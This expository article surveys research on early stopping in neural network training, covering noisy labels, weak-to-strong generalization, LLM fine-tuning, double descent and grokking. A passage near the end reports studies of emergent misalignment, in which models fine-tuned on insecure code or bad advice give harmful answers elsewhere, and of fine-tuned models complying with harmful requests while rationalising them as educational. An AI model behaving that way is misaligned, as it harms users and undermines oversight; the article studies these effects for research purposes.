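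At the start, the overlap between the weights and either direction is about 1/√d. The average push towards a direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, where k is the order of the lowest statistic that reveals the direction. With d = 100, the overlap is about 0.1, so the push is proportional to 0.1 for the first direction and to 0.1³, or 0.001, for the second. Bardone and colleagues proved that the neuron finds the first direction after a number of examples roughly proportional to d, ignoring logarithmic factors, but needs at least about d³ examples to find the second. For d = 100, that is on the order of a hundred examples for the first direction and a million for the second.

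Real networks learn much faster than this. A grey CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and 1,024³ is about a billion, far more examples than the diffusion model could have seen in 1,000 steps. A second theorem suggests one reason. If an example's components along the two directions are positively correlated, and the starting weights have components of the same sign along both, the neuron finds both directions in a time nearly proportional to d. Once it has found the first, the gradient towards the second is much stronger. Low-order statistics may therefore help a network find the finer ones, and where they do, the stage in which the network relies on low-order statistics alone can be short.

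### Frequent patterns or low-order ones

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks learn frequent patterns first, which would explain much of this evidence without any preference for low-order statistics. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in text, because a pair of words can't occur more often than either word in it, and a triple can't occur more often than the pairs in it. "New York", for example, is at most as common as "New". A network that learned patterns only in order of frequency would therefore also tend to learn words, then pairs, then triples.

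Frequency clearly has some influence of its own. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied models that compare entities, for example countries by area. Text mentions a few entities very often and most rarely, and in controlled experiments this imbalance produced an early phase in which the models relied on frequency.

Frequency isn't the whole explanation, however, because in the solvable models the neuron learns low-order structure first even though it is no more frequent than high-order structure. Every example in the rectangle data contributes to the means, the covariances and the sharp edges, and every example in the diffusion theory has a component along both special directions. Whether the order of a statistic matters as much in natural text and photographs is an open question.

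An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying frequency and order independently. Each sequence would follow one of two rules, which would use separate sets of tokens of the same size. Under the pair rule, the next token depends on the previous one. Under the triple rule, it depends on the previous two together, and neither alone gives any information. Knowing the rule would reduce the loss on a sequence by the same amount in both cases. Only the share of sequences that follow each rule would change between runs.

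If only frequency matters, a network will learn both rules at the same time when each covers half the sequences, and will otherwise learn the more common one first. If the number of tokens in a rule also matters, the network will learn the pair rule first even when the two are equally common. Researchers could then raise the share of the triple rule until the network learned both together, which would measure how much extra frequency makes up for one extra token. Theory suggests that the triple rule might have to be far more common. In the earlier kernel example with 400 inputs, a quadratic pattern would have to be roughly 400 times as common as a linear one to be learned as soon.

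*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) uses a similar design, with artificial tasks that differ in both frequency and complexity. It measures complexity by how a task's structure is spread over modes of different strength, not by the order of its statistics. A common task could be learned after a rarer but simpler one, so frequency alone did not predict the learning order. A measure of usefulness that combined frequency and complexity predicted the losses well.

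## Noisy labels and the case for stopping early

When some training labels are wrong, there is a standard argument for stopping early:

1. Correctly labelled examples share structure, because inputs of the same class tend to look alike and have the same label.
2. Wrong labels share no structure, because the mistakes have nothing to do with the inputs.
3. Gradient descent fits shared structure first.
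4. For a while, therefore, the model predicts the true label even for training examples that carry a wrong one.
5. Fitting the wrong labels afterwards makes predictions on new inputs worse, so training should end before that happens.

The first four steps can hold without the fifth. Suppose a linear model has 100 training examples whose true label is +1, but 20 of them carry the label −1. Each example has a shared input of 1 and a private input of 0.5, which is zero in all the others. The kernel matrix divided by n has an eigenvalue of about 1 for moving all the predictions together, and 0.0025 for each way of moving them relative to one another. Under gradient flow from zero weights, all 100 predictions first rise towards the average label, 0.6. After about t = 3, the prediction for a mislabelled example is close to

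0.6 − 1.6·(1 − e^(−0.0025t)),

which stays positive until t = 188. Up to then the model is right about all 100 examples, and after that it reproduces the 20 mistakes.

As in the Harvard group's theorem, the model keeps classifying new examples correctly however long it trains, so stopping early helps only with recovering the true labels of the training set. The fifth step holds only if memorising a wrong label also changes the predictions for new inputs.

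Experiments on photographs give good evidence for the earlier steps. Chatterjee and Zielinski gave half the ImageNet training images random labels and found that gradients agreed more among the correctly labelled images, which the network learned much faster. They add that the gradients of wrongly labelled images may also agree somewhat, which would explain why test accuracy drops as a network fits those images. They offer a second reason to stop early. An example's gradient shrinks once the model has fitted it, so a few unusual examples dominate the updates late in training.

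### A guarantee for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned the first four steps into a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of similar size, with every input within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All the points in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class can have several clusters, so the classes need not be linearly separable. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ.

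The theorem allows up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. The errors can follow any pattern, and can even all be wrong in the same way, as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones by enough in every cluster.

The theorem requires ρ to be at most δ/8 and the clusters to be tight. The hidden layer must be wide compared with the number of clusters, but need not be wide compared with the number of examples. Under these conditions, gradient descent on squared loss needs at most a number of steps proportional to K. When it stops, with high probability, the output for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre is closer to the number assigned to the true class than to that of any other class. This includes the mislabelled training examples and new inputs from the same clusters.

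With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9, and only 1 in 36 can be wrong. The tolerance depends on δ because the early output for a cluster is close to its average label. A share ρ of wrong labels can shift that average by up to 2ρ, and the nearest class number is still the right one if the shift is below δ/2. This gives ρ < δ/4, twice the theorem's limit. The low tolerance for many classes comes largely from placing them all on one line. A classifier with a separate output for each class would only need the true label to be the most common one in each cluster.

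Li and colleagues also compared how far the weights move to fit the true labels and to fit a wrong one. At the stopping time, when the network fits the true labels, the weights are a distance of order √K from where they started. To fit even one wrong label, the network must produce outputs that differ by at least δ for two inputs at most ε₀ apart. A second theorem shows that magnifying such a small difference requires the weights to move a distance of order δ/ε₀ or more. For clusters as tight as the first theorem requires, this distance is at least of order K². Ignoring constants, with K = 100 clusters the weights move a distance of 10 to fit the true labels and at least 10,000 to fit a single wrong one.

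The proof uses the same spectral argument as for kernels. Tight clusters give the kernel matrix K large eigenvalues, one per cluster, and the true labels lie along the corresponding eigenvectors, while the wrong labels lie mostly along the others. Li and colleagues calculated the matrix of gradients for a network trained on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, using 10,000 images and 270,000 weights. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest, so real images have something like the assumed structure, though their clusters are hardly as tight. Neither theorem shows that predictions on new inputs get worse after the stopping time.

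### Before and after memorisation

Li and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits, after replacing some labels with random ones. When they replaced half, about 45% of the labels were wrong, since one random digit in ten is right by chance. With early stopping, the network predicted the true label for nearly 100% of the training images, and its test accuracy was high. After 200 epochs, its test accuracy had fallen, and it had fitted almost all the labels it was given, so it agreed with the true ones on only about 55% of the training images.

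*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same two phases in other networks and proved that they occur even in simple linear models. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. The pattern also occurs with real labelling errors. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) used images whose labels no person had checked, and at the best stopping point the networks had fitted almost all the clean examples and very few of the noisy ones.

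The second phase hurts some networks more than others. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, the larger, deeper networks did not need early stopping.

If the mistakes are random, choosing the stopping time doesn't require clean labels. Suppose there are two classes and each held-out label is wrong with probability q, whatever the input. A model with true accuracy a then has an expected score of

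(1 − 2q)·a + q

on the noisy labels. With q = 0.2, true accuracies of 90% and 80% give scores of 74% and 68%. The noisy score is lower and varies less, but it peaks at the same time as the true accuracy. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) chose stopping times in this way, and most of the standard methods it tested did significantly worse without early stopping.

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) proposes another stopping rule, which applies when the share of wrong labels is known. If that share is 40%, training ends when the training error falls to 40%. The rule assumes that the network fits every correct label before any wrong one. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because networks also learn unusual but correctly labelled examples late.

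### Overconfidence in logistic regression

Labels can be noisy without anyone making a mistake. If 73% of patients with a given test result have a disease, 27% of the labels for that result will contradict the best prediction. A doctor would want the model to output 0.73, and training for too long can push the output away from that value even when the predicted class stays right.

Logistic regression predicts the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the predicted class matches the label y. In an overparameterised model, some weights w give every training example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite weights minimise the training loss. Under gradient descent the weights grow without limit while their direction settles, and nearly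 all the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

For the patients above, the true weights give a score w·x of 1. If the learned weights have the right direction but are ten times too long, the score is 10 and the predicted probability is 0.99995. The average loss on new patients with this result rises from 0.58 with the true weights to 2.7, because the model assigns a probability near 1 to an outcome that fails to occur 27% of the time. If the weights are a hundred times too long, the average loss is 27.

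In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian inputs, labels that follow a logistic model with a constant amount of noise, and at least as many input directions as examples. They proved that, under these conditions, the loss on new data goes to infinity as training continues, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant, however large the training set. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows.

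One such time is when the training loss first falls to the loss of the true weights. The true weights disagree with some of the noisy labels, so gradient descent reaches this level after finitely many steps. Wu and colleagues show that, one step earlier, the distance between the learned and true weights is at most the length of the true weights. The learned weights are therefore at most twice as long as the true ones, which rules out extreme overconfidence. The rule resembles the discrepancy principle for regression, but it requires knowing the true weights, so in practice an engineer would have to use held-out data instead. It would be better to monitor the held-out loss than the accuracy, because accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence.

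Shrinking the final weights would also make the model less confident, but it wouldn't correct their direction, which can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues studied problems in which only a few directions carry signal and the total number of directions exceeds the number of examples n by a factor of about ln n. In these problems, the error rate of any linear classifier that fits every training label exceeds the best possible rate by at least an amount of order 1/√(ln n). Halving that amount requires raising n to the fourth power, from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the excess error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, when the true weights and the total variance of the inputs are bounded. Halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

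A penalty on the squared length of the weights also provides these benefits. Its solution points within 45° of the early-stopped one, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. Wu and colleagues' guarantees for early stopping apply to the penalty with little change.

### Labels from a weaker model

The argument so far assumes that the labelling mistakes are scattered. If a labeller makes the same mistake on every input of some kind, the wrong labels share structure too. For example, a small model that classifies film reviews by counting positive words will mislabel most of the sarcastic ones. In the setting of Li and colleagues' theorem, whole clusters then have the wrong label, and the guarantee fails.

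Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If the small model is 60% accurate, and the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels but would reach 90% with true labels, it has recovered half the gap.

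Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels mainly bring out what the student learned in pretraining.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes. It was not memorising individual labels in the usual sense, because it had not yet seen any example twice. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

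Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks and about 5 more in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. If the full gap is 30 points of accuracy, as in the example, recovering another 15% of it adds 4.5 points of accuracy.

Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best point to stop. They call this cheating and say it isn't a valid method, since true labels would be missing in the situation they care about. Stopping according to the weak labels recovered 10 points less on the language tasks, so it captured only about a third of the possible gain. Held-out weak labels are a poor guide because a student that copies all its supervisor's mistakes scores 100% on them. The scores from stopping with true labels may also be slightly too high, because each is the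 maximum of a noisy curve.

Changing the loss helped more than changing the stopping time. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the advantage of using true rather than weak labels to decide when to stop shrank from 15 points to about 5.

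Later theoretical work suggests that the need for early stopping depends on the setting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds and concludes that the student should not train for too long on weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant weakly labelled data, a student stopped at a suitable time fits every training example whose weak label is correct. It adds that early stopping is not strictly necessary with a finite sample, but is essential in a related theory where the student trains on the whole distribution of weak labels. With unlimited data, the student can fit the weak labels only by imitating the supervisor completely. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that, in ridge regression, a well-regularised student can compensate for an under-regularised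 teacher. Early stopping acts much like ridge, so it should help in the same way when the teacher's errors come from fitting noise.

Other researchers have worked on the labels instead. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that strong models overfit weak labels on mathematics problems. Removing answers that seemed wrong could leave a poorer set of questions and make the strong model worse at hard ones. Their method improves both the labels and the questions. It recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models.

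The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes seems to matter more than the number. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the student's gains to knowledge that one model has and the other lacks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves, for a simple type of student, that only the part of the supervisor's errors that the student can absorb affects the result. It estimates that part from a set of clean labels. Clean labels would also answer the objection to choosing a stopping time. With a thousand of them, an accuracy of 80% can be measured with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Collecting clean labels is practical for today's tasks, but not for questions that no person can answer.

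### Fine-tuning language models

Early stopping can also help when every label is correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions, some of which the model could already answer. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it got worse at answering other questions from memory. The table gives its test accuracy after 5 to 10 epochs, when it did best on held-out questions, and after 50 epochs, when it had fitted every training answer.

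| Facts in the training set | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| All unknown to the model | 37.5% | 25.8% |

When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the original model answered reliably. An unknown fact has little in common with other examples, so the model has to memorise it separately, much as it would a wrong label. Removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the damage, even when training ran for 50 epochs.

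More recently, researchers have applied early stopping to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both very large. In each of seven training runs where the effect appeared, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that checkpoint had learned 93% of the task. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and the lowest was 75%. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was safe by this measure up to step 8 of 40.

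The result is promising but limited. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and the same test was used to select and evaluate the checkpoints. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. When the models trained on bad medical advice, which is more similar to the harm itself, early stopping avoided the broader untruthfulness in 67% of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, which suggests a trade-off between fitting the data and staying aligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as response length.

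The right time to stop also depends on the harm to be avoided. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, measured how much training text fine-tuned models could repeat word for word. This amount rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation score peaked, so the usual rule of stopping at that peak would be too late to protect private text. They instead stopped when a count of repeated short word sequences rose, which reduced memorisation with little loss in performance.

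Stopping when validation loss rises can end training far too soon for models that learn to reason step by step. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on worked solutions from a stronger model. With the number of updates fixed, 128 epochs on 400 solutions gave accuracies 12 to 26 points higher on three benchmarks than one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose as the epochs increased, so choosing models by validation loss would have ruled out the better ones. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which it did in 24% of attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32.

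Training on solutions with wrong final answers did no harm in these experiments. After 16 epochs, a model trained only on them scored 40.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for one trained on correct solutions. The steps of a failed solution may still be good examples of reasoning, in which case a wrong final answer is not noise in the sense of the original argument.

But more training was not always better. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 29.1% with 8 epochs and 12.4% with 128, though the 128-epoch run also had fewer distinct examples. The quality of the teacher mattered too. When Olmo3-7B learned from a model with 0.6 billion weights, the best share of problems it solved in at least one attempt fell from 54.0% to 49.5% as the training budget quadrupled. With a teacher of 8 billion weights, that share rose from 55.0% to 66.6%. Kopiczko and colleagues compare the decline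 with the smaller teacher to the one that Burns and colleagues saw.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, followed single training runs on mathematics solutions and found that performance in other areas often dipped before it recovered. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning, but after eight it scored 68.9% on that test, above its original 64.2%. A patience rule that monitored this score could have ended training during the dip. Clear overfitting appeared mainly in runs that doubled both the learning rate and the number of epochs and never lowered the rate. Unlike reasoning, safety got worse, and the fully trained models were more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after arguing in their written reasoning that the purpose was educational.

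## Networks that improve by training to the end

The standard argument for stopping early assumes that a network predicts worse once it starts fitting wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that whether this happens depends on the network, and they worked out the conditions for one solvable model. In two other patterns, epoch-wise double descent and grokking, a network can perform best long after its validation score first stops improving.

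### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

The training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs kept their correct labels, while each of the 1,400 cars was labelled cat or dog at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can only memorise it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of the training cars the network still got wrong.

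The researchers compared six kinds of model, each in three sizes with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per training image. In the simplest, they kept the convolutional filters at their random starting values and trained only the output weights. They trained every layer of the other five, which were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. They trained these five for 1,500 epochs with squared loss and averaged about 30 runs of each. They left out weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and data augmentation (random changes to the images), both of which can limit overfitting.

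In the model with fixed filters and in the smaller or shallower networks, the error on cats and dogs fell and then rose as they memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error only after they had fitted every car, and the error hardly rose after that.

The result held with cross-entropy loss, data augmentation and a falling learning rate, and with other optimizers and batch sizes. In one residual network, it held with 10% to 80% random labels, although the final accuracy varied a lot. Cars might be an easy case, because they look so unlike cats and dogs that a network can treat them separately. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. With squared loss, the deeper networks of the two larger sizes still did best after fitting all the random labels, but some of them then got visibly worse. With cross-entropy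 and augmentation, accuracy stayed close to its best.

In these experiments, fitting a label meant predicting the right class. The training loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so the runs do not show what happens when the outputs match the labels exactly.

### A kernel that learns a rule and stores exceptions

To find out whether training to the end can be the best choice even in theory, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied gradient flow with a fixed kernel. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. A linear rule gives the label, +1 or −1, for most examples, and a share ε of the labels are coin flips. When d is large, and the number of examples n grows in proportion to it, the kernel matrix is approximately

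K ≈ μ₁²·C + μ⋆²·I,

apart from a constant that does not affect the errors. The entries of C are the similarities x·x′/d between training inputs, and I has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The first part is a linear kernel, through which the model learns the rule. The second part, like the diagonal remainder in the kernel of a wide network, affects only one training example at a time, so the model can use it to store exceptions.

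At the end of training, the model fits every label. On new inputs, though, it predicts like a linear model that has fitted only a share

s/(s + b), where b = μ⋆²/μ₁²,

of each direction of C with eigenvalue s. This is the filter of ridge regression with penalty b. The storage part therefore works as a built-in ridge penalty, because whatever the model stores privately it does not attribute to the rule.

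The best penalty depends on how noisy the labels are. A linear function of the inputs can account for a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of the variance in the labels, and the rest acts as noise. Some of this noise remains even when ε is zero, since a linear function cannot reproduce labels that are all +1 or −1. The best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, (1 − a²)/a². Setting b equal to it gives a threshold for the ratio μ₁/μ⋆:

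c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

With ε = 0.1, the threshold for μ₁/μ⋆ is 1/√(π/(2 × 0.81) − 1), or about 1.03. If the ratio is above 1.03, the built-in penalty is too weak, the test error eventually rises, and stopping early helps. If it is 1.03 or lower, the test error falls until the end of training. The threshold does not depend on the number of examples or the size of the starting weights.

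For the ReLU kernel from the theory of wide networks, the linear coefficient and the remainder on the diagonal are both 1/4, so μ₁/μ⋆ is 1. The threshold equals 1 when about 11% of the labels are random. On these data, a model with this kernel should therefore train to the end if 10% of the labels are random, but should stop early if 20% are, because the threshold then falls to 0.83.

A kernel exactly at the threshold does better at the end of training than any other kernel in the family does at any time, even though it has fitted every random label. Below the threshold, a kernel still does best at the end of training, but its built-in penalty is too strong, and a different kernel would predict better. A model that gains nothing from early stopping is therefore not necessarily a good one. When the researchers trained kernels on the cats, dogs and cars, some also lost little or nothing by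 training to the end, yet their final errors differed substantially.

Above the threshold, the benefit of early stopping can be small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped this benefit for a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, which needs early stopping once more than 26% of the labels are random. The contours on their map mark reductions in test error of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

Above the threshold, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty always beats early stopping, because it can raise the built-in penalty to exactly the best value. With ε = 0.1 and a ratio of 2, the built-in penalty is 0.25 and the best one is 0.94, so adding 0.69 gives the ideal filter. Early stopping produces a filter with a different shape, which does not match the ideal one at any finite time. The rule in this model is equally likely to point in any direction, which also favours ridge in ordinary regression.

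The theory does not explain the photograph experiments. Its kernel is fixed, whereas a deep network's kernel changes during training. Nobody has shown that large, deep networks end up with a favourable balance between learning rules and storing exceptions, or explained why size and depth would help. Earlier analyses of shallow networks that do learn features concluded instead that fitting the noise eventually makes predictions worse. The threshold also depends on the assumption that the rule has no special relation to the strong directions of the data, which may well be false for photographs.

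### Epoch-wise double descent

Sometimes test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single training run. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) called this epoch-wise double descent in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, after making 20% of the labels wrong.

How test error changed during training depended on the network's width. The narrowest networks never fitted the training set, and their test error fell throughout. Networks of medium width barely fitted it by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early gave the lowest error. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose until they had nearly fitted the training set, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than the first minimum.

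Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak by effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with training time. They suggest that when it roughly equals the size of the training set, the network can learn hardly more than one function that fits all the labels, and the wrong labels distort that function badly. Once the complexity is larger, many functions fit, and SGD can find one that the wrong labels distort less.

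Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give a different explanation, in which parts of the model learn at different speeds and each part has its own best stopping time. In linear regression, for example, the error along each direction falls while the model is mainly fitting signal, then rises as it fits noise. If the directions reach their minima at very different times, the total error can fall, rise, and then fall again.

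Suppose the labels are so noisy that fully fitting a direction adds an error of σ²/n = 1. One direction is strong, with eigenvalue 1 and signal sβ² = 1, and another is weak, with eigenvalue 0.001 and signal sβ² = 4.

| Time | Error from strong direction | Error from weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.99 | 4.49 |
| 5.5 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 4.95 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
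| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The total error falls until t = 0.7, rises as the model fits noise along the strong direction, and falls again once the model starts to learn the weak one. It does not drop below its first minimum until about t = 69, roughly 100 times as long as it took to reach that minimum. A patience rule with a shorter wait would select the model at t = 0.7, whose error is 2.5 times the lowest reached in training. Stopping early still helps a little in this example, but only at the later minimum, where the error is 10% lower than at the end of training.

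Different step sizes can remove the problem. If the weak direction trained about 2,300 times faster, both minima would come at the same time and the total would be 1.30, lower than at any time in the table. Heckel and Yilmaz tried a version of this on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the convolutional ones, and giving it a smaller learning rate eliminated the double descent and lowered the best test error. Slowing the later half of an 18-layer ResNet also removed the second dip.

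These interventions are good evidence that learning speeds matter in the two networks. Heckel and Yilmaz also measured how much the convolutional network's predictions varied between training sets. This variance kept rising during training, whereas in double descent with model size it typically rises and then falls. Their theorem for two-layer networks gives only an upper bound on the error, and they have no theory for the deeper networks.

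Whether training to the end beats stopping early depends on the amount of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) concludes that double descent occurs only when noise is above some level, but that with too much noise the second fall in test error does not make up for the rise, so early stopping gives the best result. On clean data, early stopping makes little difference. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the dip in test accuracy was absent without label noise and grew as the noise rose from 10% to 20%. The second fall also depends on network width. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which also used 20% noisy labels, convolutional networks below a certain width showed no second fall within 4,000 epochs.

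Test error clearly rose and then fell in the wide ResNets of Nakkiran and colleagues, but there was almost no such rise in the large networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová. The experiments differed in the number of classes, the amount of data and the optimizer, so comparing them does not show which difference was responsible.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set perfectly while still performing at chance on new examples, and learns to predict them only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in a small transformer learning division modulo 97 (*Grokking*, 2022). In this arithmetic, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol and trained on half of all possible equations.

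Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The labels contained no errors, so the network had no label noise to fit.

The wait grew sharply as the training set shrank. On a task of combining permutations, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% of them made the wait 40% to 50% longer. With much larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes the researchers tried.

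*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) proposes that both phenomena arise because a network learns different patterns at different speeds. In double descent, the patterns it learns quickly already work fairly well on new examples. In grokking, they hardly work on new examples, so test accuracy stays near chance until the network learns a slower pattern that generalizes.

The most detailed recent account is *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026), which examines how models with almost equal training errors can have such different test errors. Its explanation depends on which norm, or measure of the size of the weights, training keeps small. Suppose a linear model has two inputs and the true weights are (1, 0), so only the first input matters. Its one training example has inputs (2, 1) and label 2, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2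 fit it. The solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values, is (1, 0), the true weights. The solution with the smallest ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is (0.8, 0.4), which wrongly uses the second input.

Kur and colleagues studied regression with many inputs and a penalty on the norm of the weights. They calculated how much the test error changes per unit of training error as the penalty shrinks and the training error approaches zero. For norms between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, an exact fit predicts better than a near-exact one when the inputs far outnumber the examples and the true weights are sparse enough (mostly zero). The gain is larger for norms closer to ℓ₁ and for sparser true weights. With the ℓ₁ norm, noiseless labels and just enough examples to recover the true weights, the gain per unit of training error has no upper limit.

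In an even more extreme construction, the training error is practically zero throughout. The construction uses a family of norms that combine ℓ₁ with the largest absolute weight. A small change to the norm switches the solution from one that recovers the true weights to one that predicts no better than always outputting zero.

With the ℓ₁ norm, label noise reverses the advantage of an exact fit, making it worse than a near-exact one. With the ℓ₂ norm, an exact fit has no such advantage even when labels are clean, and noise makes it harmful. For norms in between, an exact fit can still be better if the true weights are sparse, but it does harm if they follow a bell curve. The case for training to the end is therefore strongest for tasks like modular arithmetic, which have clean labels and a compact rule.

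Kur and colleagues tested these predictions on diagonal linear networks, in which small starting weights favour solutions with a small ℓ₁ norm. As predicted, the late improvement was larger with smaller starting weights and sparser ground truths. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the improvement was larger when the researchers scaled down the network's output. This fits the theory only loosely, because nobody has identified what is sparse inside the transformer. The theory also describes a series of penalised fits rather than training over time, so it predicts the size of the improvement but not the delay before it.

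Other models do predict the delay, but its cause differs between them. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies ridge regression trained by gradient descent. Some parts of the starting weights do not affect predictions on the training examples, so they get no gradient, but they make predictions on new inputs worse. Only weight decay removes them, so halving it doubles the delay.

But grokking can also happen without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model in which every input contains one weak feature that always gives the right label and many features that are pure noise. The model quickly uses the noise features to fit most training labels. It learns the useful feature slowly, through a product of two weights, as in a two-layer linear network. This delay is longer when the useful feature is weaker.

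Weight decay can prevent the improvement. Gning and Dohmatob ran the model with 400 examples, 360 noise features and a useful feature of strength 0.01. The model never reached 95% test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.001, but it did with smaller values. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they can fit every label without the useful feature, leaving no error to learn it from. In that case, test accuracy with weight decay ends at chance level no matter how long training lasts.

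### How long a patience rule would have to wait

In the run on division modulo 97, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again. A patience rule that monitored this loss would return the network from about step 100, which is useless for new equations. A rule that monitored accuracy instead would have to allow about 100,000 steps with hardly any progress, over 100 times as long as the network took to fit its training set.

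For large, deep networks with noisy labels, the validation curve is nearly flat. If the error is 20%, a validation set of 2,000 images measures it with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, more than twice the largest benefit marked on Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map. Chance would then largely determine when a rule with a short patience period stops training. Stopping may reduce accuracy only slightly if training has already reached the plateau, but it can reduce it more if the error is still falling slowly.

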